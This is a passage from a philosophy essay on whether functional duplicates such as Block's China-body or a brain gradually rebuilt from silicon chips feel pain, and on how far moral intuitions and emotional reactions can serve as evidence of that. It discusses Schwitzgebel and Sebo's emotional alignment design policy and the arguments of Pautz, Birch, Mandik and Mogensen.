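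Incidental disgust, which comes from something unrelated to the case being judged, seems to have very little effect on moral judgment. Some early experiments suggested that people judge wrongdoing more harshly when they smell something foul or have just had a bitter drink. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) combined 50 studies in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* and found a small average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. When they corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results, the effect disappeared. So a bad smell in the room probably has little effect on a reader's verdict on the China-body. But the analysis did not cover disgust at the case itself, so disgust at the fleas may still influence the verdict.

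### When the victim is only described

The argument from harm usually begins with a reader who feels no outrage on reading a description of the China-body, which nobody has seen. There are good reasons to expect this reaction even if the body would be in agony. Block mostly describes how the system works and says little about the victim. Küster and Swiderska suggest that their pictures may have made harm more noticeable than written stories do. Wieringa and colleagues mention an experiment in which people hesitated more before striking a bug-shaped robot with a hammer if they had first read a story about its personal preferences and experiences, although the story gave the robot no new capacity to feel the blow.

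If Tomasik is right that our reactions have decent precision but often fail to occur, then outrage is stronger evidence that a victim feels pain than calm is that it doesn't. Suppose, using invented figures, that readers of short descriptions feel outrage in 30 of 100 cases where the victim is in agony and in 5 of 100 where it feels nothing. The last column starts from even odds that the victim feels pain.

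| Reader's reaction | Victim is in agony | Victim feels nothing | What the reaction suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 30 | 5 | 86% chance of pain |
| Calm | 70 | 95 | 58% chance of no pain |

Outrage at harming a functional duplicate would be strong evidence that it feels pain, but calm would be only weak evidence that it doesn't, because we are more likely to miss real pain than to feel outrage when there is none.

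Even these figures probably overstate how far outrage and disgust can be trusted in the case of a functional duplicate. It would scream and plead whether or not it felt pain, so the rates of 30 and 5 should be much closer together.

Descriptions do sometimes move people. People grieve for characters in novels, and Schwitzgebel and Sebo observe that some cry more at the animated film *Grave of the Fireflies* than at anything in real life. Staying calm after a long, intimate story told from the body's point of view would therefore be stronger evidence than staying calm after Block's, though such a story could hardly be neutral about whether the body has feelings.

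### Why not ignore emotion altogether?

Feelings have a place in the inquiry because they are often accurate. A parent who hears a particular kind of scream runs before thinking, and is usually right to. Someone who felt nothing at the sight of torture would probably miss much suffering that others notice at once.

A philosopher couldn't avoid the problem by using only moral theories, either. As Schwitzgebel and Garza point out, people accept or reject theories partly by asking whether the results seem right. For example, one simple theory tells us to maximise pleasure. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets far more pleasure from everything than we do, say a hundred units from each cookie where a human gets one. The theory seems to require us to give it all the cookies. Many people reject the theory with no evidence except that this result seems absurd.

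The linking premise also rests on intuitions, such as the thought that surgery is less bad under anaesthetic. A functionalist who dismisses the harm judgement because it is an intuition would have to dismiss those too, leaving little reason to think that pain matters. Harrison compares moral intuition to a crackly phone line, but likewise does not advise ignoring our intuitions.

The use of intuition in this particular case needs defending. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare ethics to physics. Common-sense physics works well for throwing stones and loading baskets, but fails completely for very small or very fast things. Our moral reactions developed among humans and other animals, and may be just as unreliable when the victim is a body run by a billion people. Physicists can correct their intuitions with good theories, but moral theories themselves depend on intuitions. So even if our moral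 intuitions have a good record with people and dogs, that gives us only limited confidence in them about the China-body, though we may have nothing much better to use.

Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest that moral facts may depend to some extent on how people would react after careful thought, just as, on one view, an object is brown because it looks brown to ordinary people in normal light. If so, our considered reactions could not be wildly mistaken about right and wrong. This would support the first step of the argument from harm, that hurting the duplicate is not comparably wrong. But it would weaken the second, that hurting it would be comparably wrong if it felt pain as we do. Whether the duplicate feels pain surely doesn't depend on how other people react to it. So if wrongness depends partly on our reactions, the duplicate might be in agony and we might still not count hurting it as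 comparably wrong.

Schwitzgebel and Garza would resist that result. They think some moral facts hold regardless of what a society comes to feel. One is that it would be a disaster to create large numbers of artificial beings with our capacity for joy and suffering and then torture them for trivial reasons. This view protects the second step, but it also means our reactions could be badly wrong about such beings.

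### Designing machines to provoke fitting reactions

People respond to eyes, voices and pleas, so Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that engineers should design artificial beings to provoke reactions that fit their real moral status. Otherwise people may sacrifice too much or too little for them. In one imagined case, the robot ASIMO and a human stranger fall off a ship, and ASIMO cries out so convincingly that a passenger saves it and lets the stranger drown. Schwitzgebel and Garza are not worried about someone who spends money to repair a treasured toy.

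They call this the Emotional Alignment Design Policy, and Schwitzgebel developed it further with the philosopher Jeff Sebo. Schwitzgebel and Sebo say people "overshoot" when they react to something as if it had more moral status or a greater capacity for welfare than it has, and "undershoot" when they react as if it had less. A design can also provoke the wrong kind of emotion. In one of their examples, a company builds digital assistants that suffer and long for rest, but has them express satisfaction at working all 168 hours of the week.

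Telling users the truth isn't enough. If a machine has an expressive face and a label that reads "I am not sentient", people may believe that it feels nothing but still respond as if it did. The participants in the AI Harm Game may have been in a similar position. Schwitzgebel and Sebo make an exception for fiction and role-play, provided that people's ordinary attitudes return afterwards.

We can't use the policy to determine which machines have moral status. Suppose a company installs the same program in a plush toy and in a grey metal box, and users pity the toy but ignore the box. At least one design must be misleading, unless whether a machine's body is plush or metal affects its moral status. But the users' reactions don't show which. If the company used those reactions to measure moral status, every design would satisfy the policy.

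Schwitzgebel and Sebo accept that designers first have to determine a system's actual capacities and moral status, and that experts disagree about how to do this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that their policy assumes someone can assess moral standing with reasonable confidence. Where nobody can, the paper advises designers to avoid interfaces that encourage users to infer consciousness from human-like behaviour or from a system's statements about itself.

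Schwitzgebel and Sebo propose that a system's design reflect the uncertainty about whether it matters morally. Systems that are more likely to matter could have more features such as faces and voices. If a system probably has goals but probably feels nothing, its design should ideally suggest goals without suggesting feelings. This might lead users to treat machines better, but it would make users' reactions even less useful as evidence of whether a machine feels anything. If engineers give a machine a flat voice because they think it has only a 5% chance of being conscious, a user's coolness towards it partly reflects that estimate. Treating the coolness as further evidence that the machine feels nothing would count the estimate twice.

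Commercial interests may distort these reactions further. Schwitzgebel and Sebo warn that some companies will benefit from increasing users' emotional attachment and others from reducing it, for instance to avoid regulation. People who write thought experiments don't face these pressures, but they also choose what to show the reader about the victim.

### Checking a reaction

We can test what triggers a person's reaction to a duplicate. A reaction that passes every test might still have nothing to do with pain, but a failed test usually shows what else triggered it.

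One way to test a reaction of outrage or disgust is to compare it with reactions to matched cases where we know whether there is pain. Suppose a reader is given three reports of the same length and in the same dry tone. In the first, surgeons operate on a patient who is paralysed but fully conscious and feels everything. In the second, someone burns a shop dummy that plays a recorded scream. The third is about the China-body. A reader who stays calm about both the patient and the China-body has learned only that dry reports do not upset them. If they are as outraged about the dummy as about the patient, their outrage does not distinguish pain from noise.

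Another check is to change the victim's appearance and keep its organisation the same. *Feeling with a robot* describes a study in which people watched 30-second clips of humans shouting at or pushing robots, which ranged from a vacuum cleaner to an adult-sized android. They felt sorrier for the robots that looked more human. Those robots differed in more than looks, but in a thought experiment we can hold everything else fixed and give the China-body a child's face, then a metal plate with a loudspeaker, then the face of someone the reader dislikes. If the reader's verdict changes with the face, they should not attribute that change to a difference in pain.

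Delay helps to separate a considered judgement from a momentary feeling. A reader could write down a verdict today, then judge the case again a week later without looking at the first verdict. If the two differ, they should ask why. They may have realised that they had been picturing a much simpler machine, which is a good reason to prefer the second verdict. But they may just have got used to the idea of harming the duplicate, which is not a good reason, because people can get used to terrible things.

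The last check is to disclose interests. The owner of a robot mine has a motive to believe that robots feel nothing, and people who merely benefit from the mine may share it. A lonely person who loves a chatbot has the opposite motive, as does a company that sells companionship. A philosopher who has defended functionalism for thirty years would not want to find that the China-body feels nothing. Each of them can ask what they would think if the rewards were reversed. The mine owner, for example, can imagine being paid only if the robots suffer. It would be better still to ask people who have nothing to gain from either answer, and to get their verdict before telling them how it will be used.

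## If the judgement is right, what does it show about the nature of pain?

Suppose that burning the China-body is much less wrong than burning a person, and that this is because the body feels no pain like ours. Then at least one theory of pain is false, and which one depends on how closely the body matches a person.

Block's China-body runs on a machine table, so the whole system is in one state at a time. A brain has billions of cells, each in its own state and all affecting one another at once. A functionalist who thinks pain consists in this pattern of interaction can agree that the China-body feels nothing. By that standard, the China-body is not a functional duplicate, so it lacks functional pain and step 4 of the argument from harm is false.

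The table shows which systems would feel pain according to each of six theories, if each system were in a state matching that of a person with a burned hand. Hubert is Lycan's molecule-for-molecule copy of a person, built from synthetic human cells.

| What pain is | Block's China-body | A nation that copies a brain neuron by neuron | A brain of chips, one per neuron | Hubert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
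| A state in a machine table | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A pattern of interaction among neuron-like parts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A finer pattern that includes what the brain's chemistry does | No | Only if the citizens copy that too | Only if the chips copy that too | Yes |
| A biological state of nerve tissue | No | No | No | Yes |
| Something non-physical that accompanies the neuron-level pattern by a law of nature | The law leaves this open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
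| Something non-physical that accompanies only living brains | No | No | No | Yes |

If it is true that harming Block's China-body causes it no pain, this refutes only the machine-table theory. To refute neuron-level functionalism, the same judgement would have to be right about the nation that copies each neuron, and Block admits that intuition seems to fail there. The judgement also gives no special support to the view that pain is non-physical, because a biological theory explains the absence of pain equally well.

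In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel distinguishes two versions of biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on biology. On the first, ordinary computers could never match even a frog's behaviour and broad functional organisation. On the second, a computer might match the frog and still not be conscious, perhaps because consciousness needs carbon or a huge number of processes running in parallel. Only the second version can explain the harm judgement, since Block stipulates that the China-body matches us. Unlike carbon, parallel processing is part of how a system is organised, so a functionalist can accept that it matters.

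### Block's meat machines

Block returned to the biological option in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025). He distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realiser, the mechanism that carries it out. Glass and cast iron are both fragile, for instance, but glass breaks because of its disordered molecules and iron because of tiny cracks. Most scientific theories of consciousness identify it with a computational role in the brain. Block thinks their supporters have assumed without argument that the realiser makes no difference.

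According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?*, Block's leading candidate for a realiser that matters is the chemical part of the brain's electrochemical signalling. The China-body would lack this part, because its citizens signal to each other by radio rather than with neurotransmitters.

Block finds some support in evolution. Comb jellies, which probably belong to the earliest branch of the animal family tree, have a nervous system that works almost entirely by electrical signals. Every animal that people seriously consider conscious, from insects to mammals, has an electrochemical one. But Block also considers the possibility that chemical signalling simply allowed more flexible learning and behaviour, and that these are what consciousness requires. He also admits that electrical connections can inhibit other cells, so inhibition doesn't require chemical signalling.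 He thinks that if biology is crucial, we need a breakthrough to understand why.

SelfAwarePatterns objects that Block has not identified a mechanism. Whatever realises a role also has its own causes and effects at a lower level. If neurotransmitters matter because of what they do, something else might be able to do the same thing. Block may accept part of this. The physicist Sean Carroll, who interviewed him for the podcast *Mindscape*, says Block is open to the idea that a being with different chemical reactions but the same sort of physiology would be conscious. Block also calls himself a physicalist in the interview, so he thinks anything a functional duplicate lacks would be physical.

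A biological view of pain can turn into a more detailed functional one. According to IAI's *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, biological naturalism claims that a system's materials affect what it does, not that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and differ in consciousness because of their materials. If materials do matter in this way, the China-body might feel nothing because its citizens don't do everything a brain does, and functionalism would need a more detailed account of pain's role.

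If the duplicate instead lacks some property of nerve tissue that plays no functional role, it is hard to see why that property should matter morally. Someone who learns that the China-body, unlike a person, contains no neurotransmitters may still wonder why this difference should make burning the body less bad.

### From moral significance to irreducibility

Two articles in the 2017 volume of *Philosophical Perspectives* use the significance of consciousness to argue that it is not just another physical property. Cutter connects its moral significance with vagueness. As Birch (2022) reports the point, anyone who thinks that moral obligations cannot be vague has to reject plausible forms of materialism. Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

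1. Whether a being is conscious makes a difference to what we owe it.
2. If materialism is true, consciousness is a physical or functional kind that has borderline cases.
3. So if materialism is true, there can be borderline cases of what we owe a being.
4. There cannot be borderline cases of what we owe a being.
5. So materialism is false.

Evolution supports step 2. The neocortex, for example, presumably developed by tiny changes, so some of our ancestors neither clearly had one nor clearly lacked one. Step 4 is more doubtful. If you promise to reply to a letter promptly, there is no exact minute at which you break the promise. A defender of step 4 can say that this only shows that "promptly" is vague, while an animal in a trap is either suffering or not. But that defence assumes that consciousness is never borderline, which materialists have reason to deny.

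Pautz (2017), in *The Significance Argument for the Irreducibility of Consciousness*, relies on the example of Black-and-White Earth, where every object is black, grey or white on the outside and contains a smaller object of a brighter colour. A very fast chemical process links the two colours, so neither can change without the other. Mary looks at a black rock with a red rock inside. Her visual system responds to both colours, but she is conscious only of the black.

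Reductive materialists say that being conscious of a colour is the same thing as standing in some physical relation to it. They need a relation that Mary has to the black surface and not to the red core. Pautz calls it "tracking-17". But Mary also has a relation to the red core that differs only by one extra causal step, and he calls this "tracking-18". His argument then runs:

1. If reductive materialism is true, being conscious of a colour is tracking-17 it.
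2. Tracking-17 and tracking-18 are almost exactly alike.
3. So if reductive materialism is true, Mary's relation to the red she doesn't see is almost exactly like being conscious of it.
4. But being conscious of a colour is utterly unlike any relation to a colour that one is not conscious of.
5. So reductive materialism is false.

Pautz compares the materialist to someone who says their present state is nearly identical to this morning's headache but is not an experience at all.

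Pautz makes a similar argument about reasons. Being conscious of black, grey and white gives Mary a reason to believe that black is more like grey than like white. If tracking-18 gives her no such reasons about the hidden colours, a minute physical difference has a huge effect on what she has reason to believe. If it does give her such reasons, she has reason to believe that red is more like orange than like green, though she has never seen or heard about any of them. Pautz finds both results absurd. He rejects the first because he accepts the "small difference principle" that very similar properties must have similar normative significance. On this principle, for example, we could not have a duty to prevent one degree of pain and no reason to prevent a degree almost exactly like it.

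This principle raises a problem for a biological theory of pain. Suppose pain requires nerve tissue, and a patient's brain cells differ from ours in one minor protein, just enough that they do not count as nerve tissue. The theory implies that she feels no pain. If felt pain is most of what makes burning someone wrong, then burning her would be much less wrong than burning one of us. That is hard to believe, even though the same theory seemed sensible when applied to the China-body, which differs physically from a brain in almost every way.

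Pautz concludes that consciousness is irreducible, but he allows that physical facts may *ground* it, meaning that they make it exist without being identical to it. Someone could therefore accept both the harm judgement and Pautz's argument without becoming a traditional dualist. They would still have to explain why nerve cells ground pain and a crowd with radios does not.

### Is the significance shallower than it seems?

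A materialist can use Geoffrey Lee's point that introspection does not reveal what consciousness physically is. If so, Mary cannot judge how alike the two relations are, because the difference between them might seem enormous through introspection but be physically small. The materialist can then keep the small difference principle and say that a state almost exactly like pain is almost as bad as pain, whether or not it counts as conscious.

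*It probably doesn't matter whether software can be made sentient* supports a related conclusion by imagining two physicalists, Alice and Bob, who agree about what a computer is made of and how it works. Alice thinks the computer is conscious and Bob does not. Since neither believes in non-physical properties, they can only disagree about which physical property the concept of consciousness refers to. The paper allows that one of them may be right, but argues that whether the computer matters for its own sake cannot depend on what our concepts refer to.

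Alice and Bob could have the same dispute about the China-body. Bob might answer that his claim is moral rather than conceptual, because he thinks nerve tissue matters and radios do not. The paper considers this reading and rejects it. Even if the dispute is moral, Bob would still need to give Alice a reason to care about nerve tissue.

Kammerer would welcome the shallower view of consciousness, while Dung thinks physicalists can still give consciousness its ordinary moral importance. But a materialist who accepts the harm judgement can hardly take the shallower view. The China-body differs from a person in materials and fine organisation. If such differences carry little moral weight, burning the China-body should be about as wrong as burning a person, so the judgement can be right only if some difference between them matters a great deal morally. Dualists can say that the China-body lacks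 felt pain, which they take to be a nonphysical property, but materialists have to find a physical difference.

### Birch and the missing fact

If a posteriori materialism, the view Birch examines, is true, there may be no fact about whether the duplicate feels pain. A posteriori materialists believe that consciousness is physical, but that nobody could work this out just by thinking about the concept. They also think that many of our ordinary beliefs about consciousness are false, so those beliefs cannot determine what the concept refers to. On their view, it must refer to whatever physical property our conscious states share.

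At least two properties fit the concept. One is a functional property, F, such as making information available throughout the brain. The other, N, is the activity of nerve cells that carries out F in humans. We always have both together, so the way we apply the concept to ourselves doesn't favour either. The philosopher Nicholas Shea suggests that the concept refers to whichever property explains the successful predictions we make with it, such as that people are more likely to remember what they consciously saw. Birch replies that both properties explain this success equally well, F in psychological terms and N in neural terms.

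Birch mainly discusses birds, fish and octopuses, which may have F without N, but he mentions that robots may too. A neuron-by-neuron duplicate is an especially clear case because it has F by construction and lacks N, having no nerve cells. On this view, then, there is no fact about whether it is conscious. Birch also holds that a being's interests deserve higher priority if they register in its conscious experience, so there is also no fact about whether the duplicate's interests deserve that priority. The judgement that burning it is much less wrong would then be neither true nor false, provided that the difference depends on consciousness. Anyone who holds that the judgement is true has to reject this form of materialism or find something that makes the concept of consciousness refer to N.

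We would still have to decide how to treat the duplicate. Birch discusses four policies, which have different results here.

| Policy towards a being with no fact about its consciousness | May you burn the duplicate for a small convenience? | May you burn a thousand duplicates to spare one person? |
|---|---|---|
| Treat it either as conscious or as unconscious, and be consistent | Only if you have chosen "unconscious" | Perhaps, if you have chosen "unconscious" |
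| Treat it exactly as if it were conscious | No | No, if numbers count |
| Treat it as conscious, but always put clearly conscious beings first | No | Yes |
| Treat it as conscious, but give its interests less weight | No | It depends on the weight |

Birch finds all four troubling. He imagines birds that evolve the ability to reflect on ethics. Their concept of consciousness would be indeterminate between F and the activity of their own nerve cells, so they could conclude that humans deserve lower priority. The China-body could likewise conclude that beings with radio networks are clearly conscious, that there is no fact about whether beings with nerve cells are conscious, and that a burned human therefore counts for less. We could not reject this reasoning without also rejecting our own. Birch adds that an unwelcome result is no reason to think the materialism behind it is false.

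### One neuron at a time

The best-known argument against biological theories is the one in which chips gradually replace a person's neurons. Godfrey-Smith (2023) says it has great intuitive force and thinks the philosopher Zenon Pylyshyn may have been the first to give it. Chalmers rules out a sudden loss of experience. He also rules out gradual fading, because the person would then be badly wrong about what they feel even though their brain was working properly.

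According to Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Block disputes that this person's brain is working properly. The person's introspection is failing completely, which sounds like a fault. Chalmers answers that every part functions as well as before, but Block objects that this assumes only functional organisation can determine whether a brain is healthy.

Mandik, in *Robot Pain*, gives a version about pain. NaturalPete feels pain. Surgeons replace his neurons one at a time until he becomes RobotPete, whose chips affect one another just as the neurons did. Mandik argues:

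1. If something would feel pain just by matching the causal organisation of a being that does, robot pain is possible.
2. Surgeons could turn you into such a match without its ever ceasing to seem to you that you are in pain.
3. If it seems to you that you are in pain, you are in pain.
4. So something that matches your causal organisation feels pain just by matching it.
5. So robot pain is possible.

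The gradual change matters because it lets you imagine being the patient and ask whether the pain would ever seem to stop. If you met only the finished robot, you would have just its behaviour and wiring to go on.

Mandik compares this with an argument against robot pain that he adapts from Searle. A man whose body is numb memorises a program and, by following it, acts exactly as if he had sprained his ankle. It does not seem to him that he is in pain, so he is not, and running a program is therefore not enough for pain. This argument depends on the converse of step 3, that nobody is in pain unless it seems to them that they are. Mandik thinks the converse is easier to doubt than step 3, because some theories allow unconscious pains. On David Rosenthal's theory, for example, a pain is conscious only if the person has a suitable thought about it, and having that thought is enough for conscious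 pain even if the pain it is about does not exist.

But Mandik's argument may rely on two different meanings of "seem". If it means that the patient believes and says that she is in pain, step 2 is easy to accept, because the chips preserve everything that produces her words and, on a functional view, her beliefs. Step 3 is then doubtful, since someone who thinks that chips cannot feel will say that the patient has the belief without the pain. If "seem" means that something feels painful to her, step 3 is easy to accept, but step 2 already assumes that chips can support feeling.

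### When may the surgeon stop using anaesthetic?

Suppose a surgeon replaces a patient's 86 billion neurons with silicon, a billion in each of 86 sessions. After each session she has to burn a small growth off the patient's hand, which remains flesh. A local anaesthetic would block the signals from the hand, but it is scarce. The surgeon is certain that the patient will feel nothing once all the neurons have been replaced. If she is right, it is acceptable for her to stop using the anaesthetic at some point.

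On the invented scale from earlier, burning a person's hand has a wrongness of 100, and 60 of those points come from felt pain. Suppose that the other 40 points apply equally to the silicon patient. The table shows how wrong it would be to burn her without anaesthetic after 43 sessions, when half of her neurons are chips.

| What happens to the pain | Wrongness after 43 sessions | What the surgeon has to accept |
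|---|---|---|
| It vanishes at a single neuron | 100 or 40 | One chip removes 60 points, and the patient notices nothing |
| It fades evenly | 70 | The patient sincerely reports agony but feels much less |
| It stays the same | 100 | Burning the finished silicon patient is as wrong as burning a person |

If the pain fades, each session removes about 0.7 points. No single session would seem to make a large moral difference, but before session 44 the surgeon might have to tell a lucid, pleading patient that it doesn't hurt as much as she thinks. Most of us would find this outrageous. We might keep using the anaesthetic just in case, but the question is whether hurting her has become less wrong given what she actually feels.

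If no session makes hurting her less wrong, then hurting a silicon duplicate is about as wrong as hurting a person, and the judgement that it is much less wrong is false. A second series of operations could replace each chip with a citizen who has a radio, until the patient is a nation that copies a brain neuron by neuron. The nation would have to run much more slowly than a brain, but we can compare burns that last equally long relative to each patient's speed.

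The operations would produce a nation that still has billions of interacting parts, unlike Block's original China-body, which works from a single letter and a table. So someone can accept the replacement argument and still judge that burning the original China-body is a minor matter. A neuron-level functionalist can hold both views, and so can a dualist like Chalmers, who thinks laws of nature connect consciousness with fine-grained organisation. A biological theorist who rules out silicon pain has to reject the replacement argument.

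One could resist this argument by denying that the chips are possible. Mogensen points out that Chalmers's conclusion concerns any system with our fine-grained organisation, and leaves open whether only neurons and similar materials can have that organisation. If only they can, the surgeon could not complete the replacement, and there could be no silicon duplicate to serve as a counterexample to functionalism.

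### Mogensen's faint handwriting

Mogensen accepts that chips could replace the neurons, but challenges the claim that the patient's experience must then either fade or suddenly disappear. Suppose a conscious experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. For a while there is no fact about whether the patient has her full original experience or none at all. She never has a mild twinge that she mistakes for agony, and we can't truly say of any particular neuron that she felt agony before its replacement and nothing afterwards.

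Some philosophers think vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot discover. On their view, a single neuron must mark the end of the patient's agony after all. Mogensen answers with an analogy in which someone writes "Kim is wearing brightly coloured yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no longer a sentence on the page. The patient's agony might likewise stay at full strength while the brain activity behind it degrades, and then end.

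This reply requires a strong view about how the parts of an experience depend on the whole. Suppose the surgeon begins by replacing the neurons that carry information about pain with chips. If pain depended on those neurons alone, the patient would soon feel no pain but still insist that she was in agony, while seeing and hearing as normal. Chalmers finds this kind of error incredible. Mogensen therefore has to say that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a brain-wide whole. On this view, she still feels all of the pain after chips have replaced all of those neurons, as long as the whole pattern counts as brain activity.

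Mogensen is confident that consciousness has borderline cases, but wavers on whether it depends on the whole in this way. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's theory is evidence that it doesn't, since the theory implies that activity in a small region at the back of the brain can be enough for a visual experience. But Mogensen notes that the theory also weakens Chalmers's argument, because if experience can occur without the brain areas involved in introspection, people may be wrong about their experiences more easily than Chalmers assumes. Mogensen therefore claims only to have exposed weaknesses in the argument, and says we should be somewhat less confident that systems very unlike us can be conscious.

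There is also a moral problem. At some stage the surgeon faces a screaming patient, and there is no fact about whether the patient is in full agony or feels nothing. The wrongness of burning the patient is indeterminate between 100 and 40, whereas it would be 70 if the pain had half faded. The surgeon then has to choose among policies like the ones Birch finds troubling. She also has to believe that whether the patient suffers depends on whether a mixture of cells and chips still counts as a brain. That looks very much like the kind of question that *It probably doesn't matter whether software can be made sentient* treats as morally irrelevant.

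### What each argument asks us to find obvious

None of these arguments avoids intuition, but they rely on it for different things.

| Argument | The intuition it needs | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| From harm | Burning the China-body is much less wrong than burning a person | Very little |
| Block's case for biology | Hardly any, since he only wants to keep the option open | Evolution, though without a known mechanism |
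| Cutter's, from vagueness | What we owe a being cannot be a borderline matter | The gradual evolution of brains |
| Pautz's | Nothing unconscious could be almost exactly like an experience | The existence of very similar physical relations |
| Birch's | Conscious interests deserve priority | A theory of how concepts refer |
| Gradual replacement | A lucid patient could not be so wrong about her own pain | The lack of any obvious place for the pain to stop |

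The intuition behind gradual replacement has one clear advantage over the harm judgement, because at the early stages it concerns a patient almost exactly like people we know. She has a human face and lives at normal speed, and there is no crowd or satellite to distract us. We can also test the intuition against known cases. Mogensen mentions Anton syndrome, in which people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see. So people can be badly wrong about whether they are having experiences of a certain kind. Chalmers can answer that these people have damaged brains while the surgeon's patient has lost no function, but this raises Block's complaint again about how Chalmers decides that a brain is healthy.

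The harm judgement and the replacement argument conflict most directly over the nation that copies a brain neuron by neuron. Someone who judges that burning it is a minor matter should say after which operation the burning stopped being a serious wrong. They could answer that there is no exact point, just as no single lost hair makes a man bald. But we can see a man losing his hair, while the patient shows no sign of feeling less pain.
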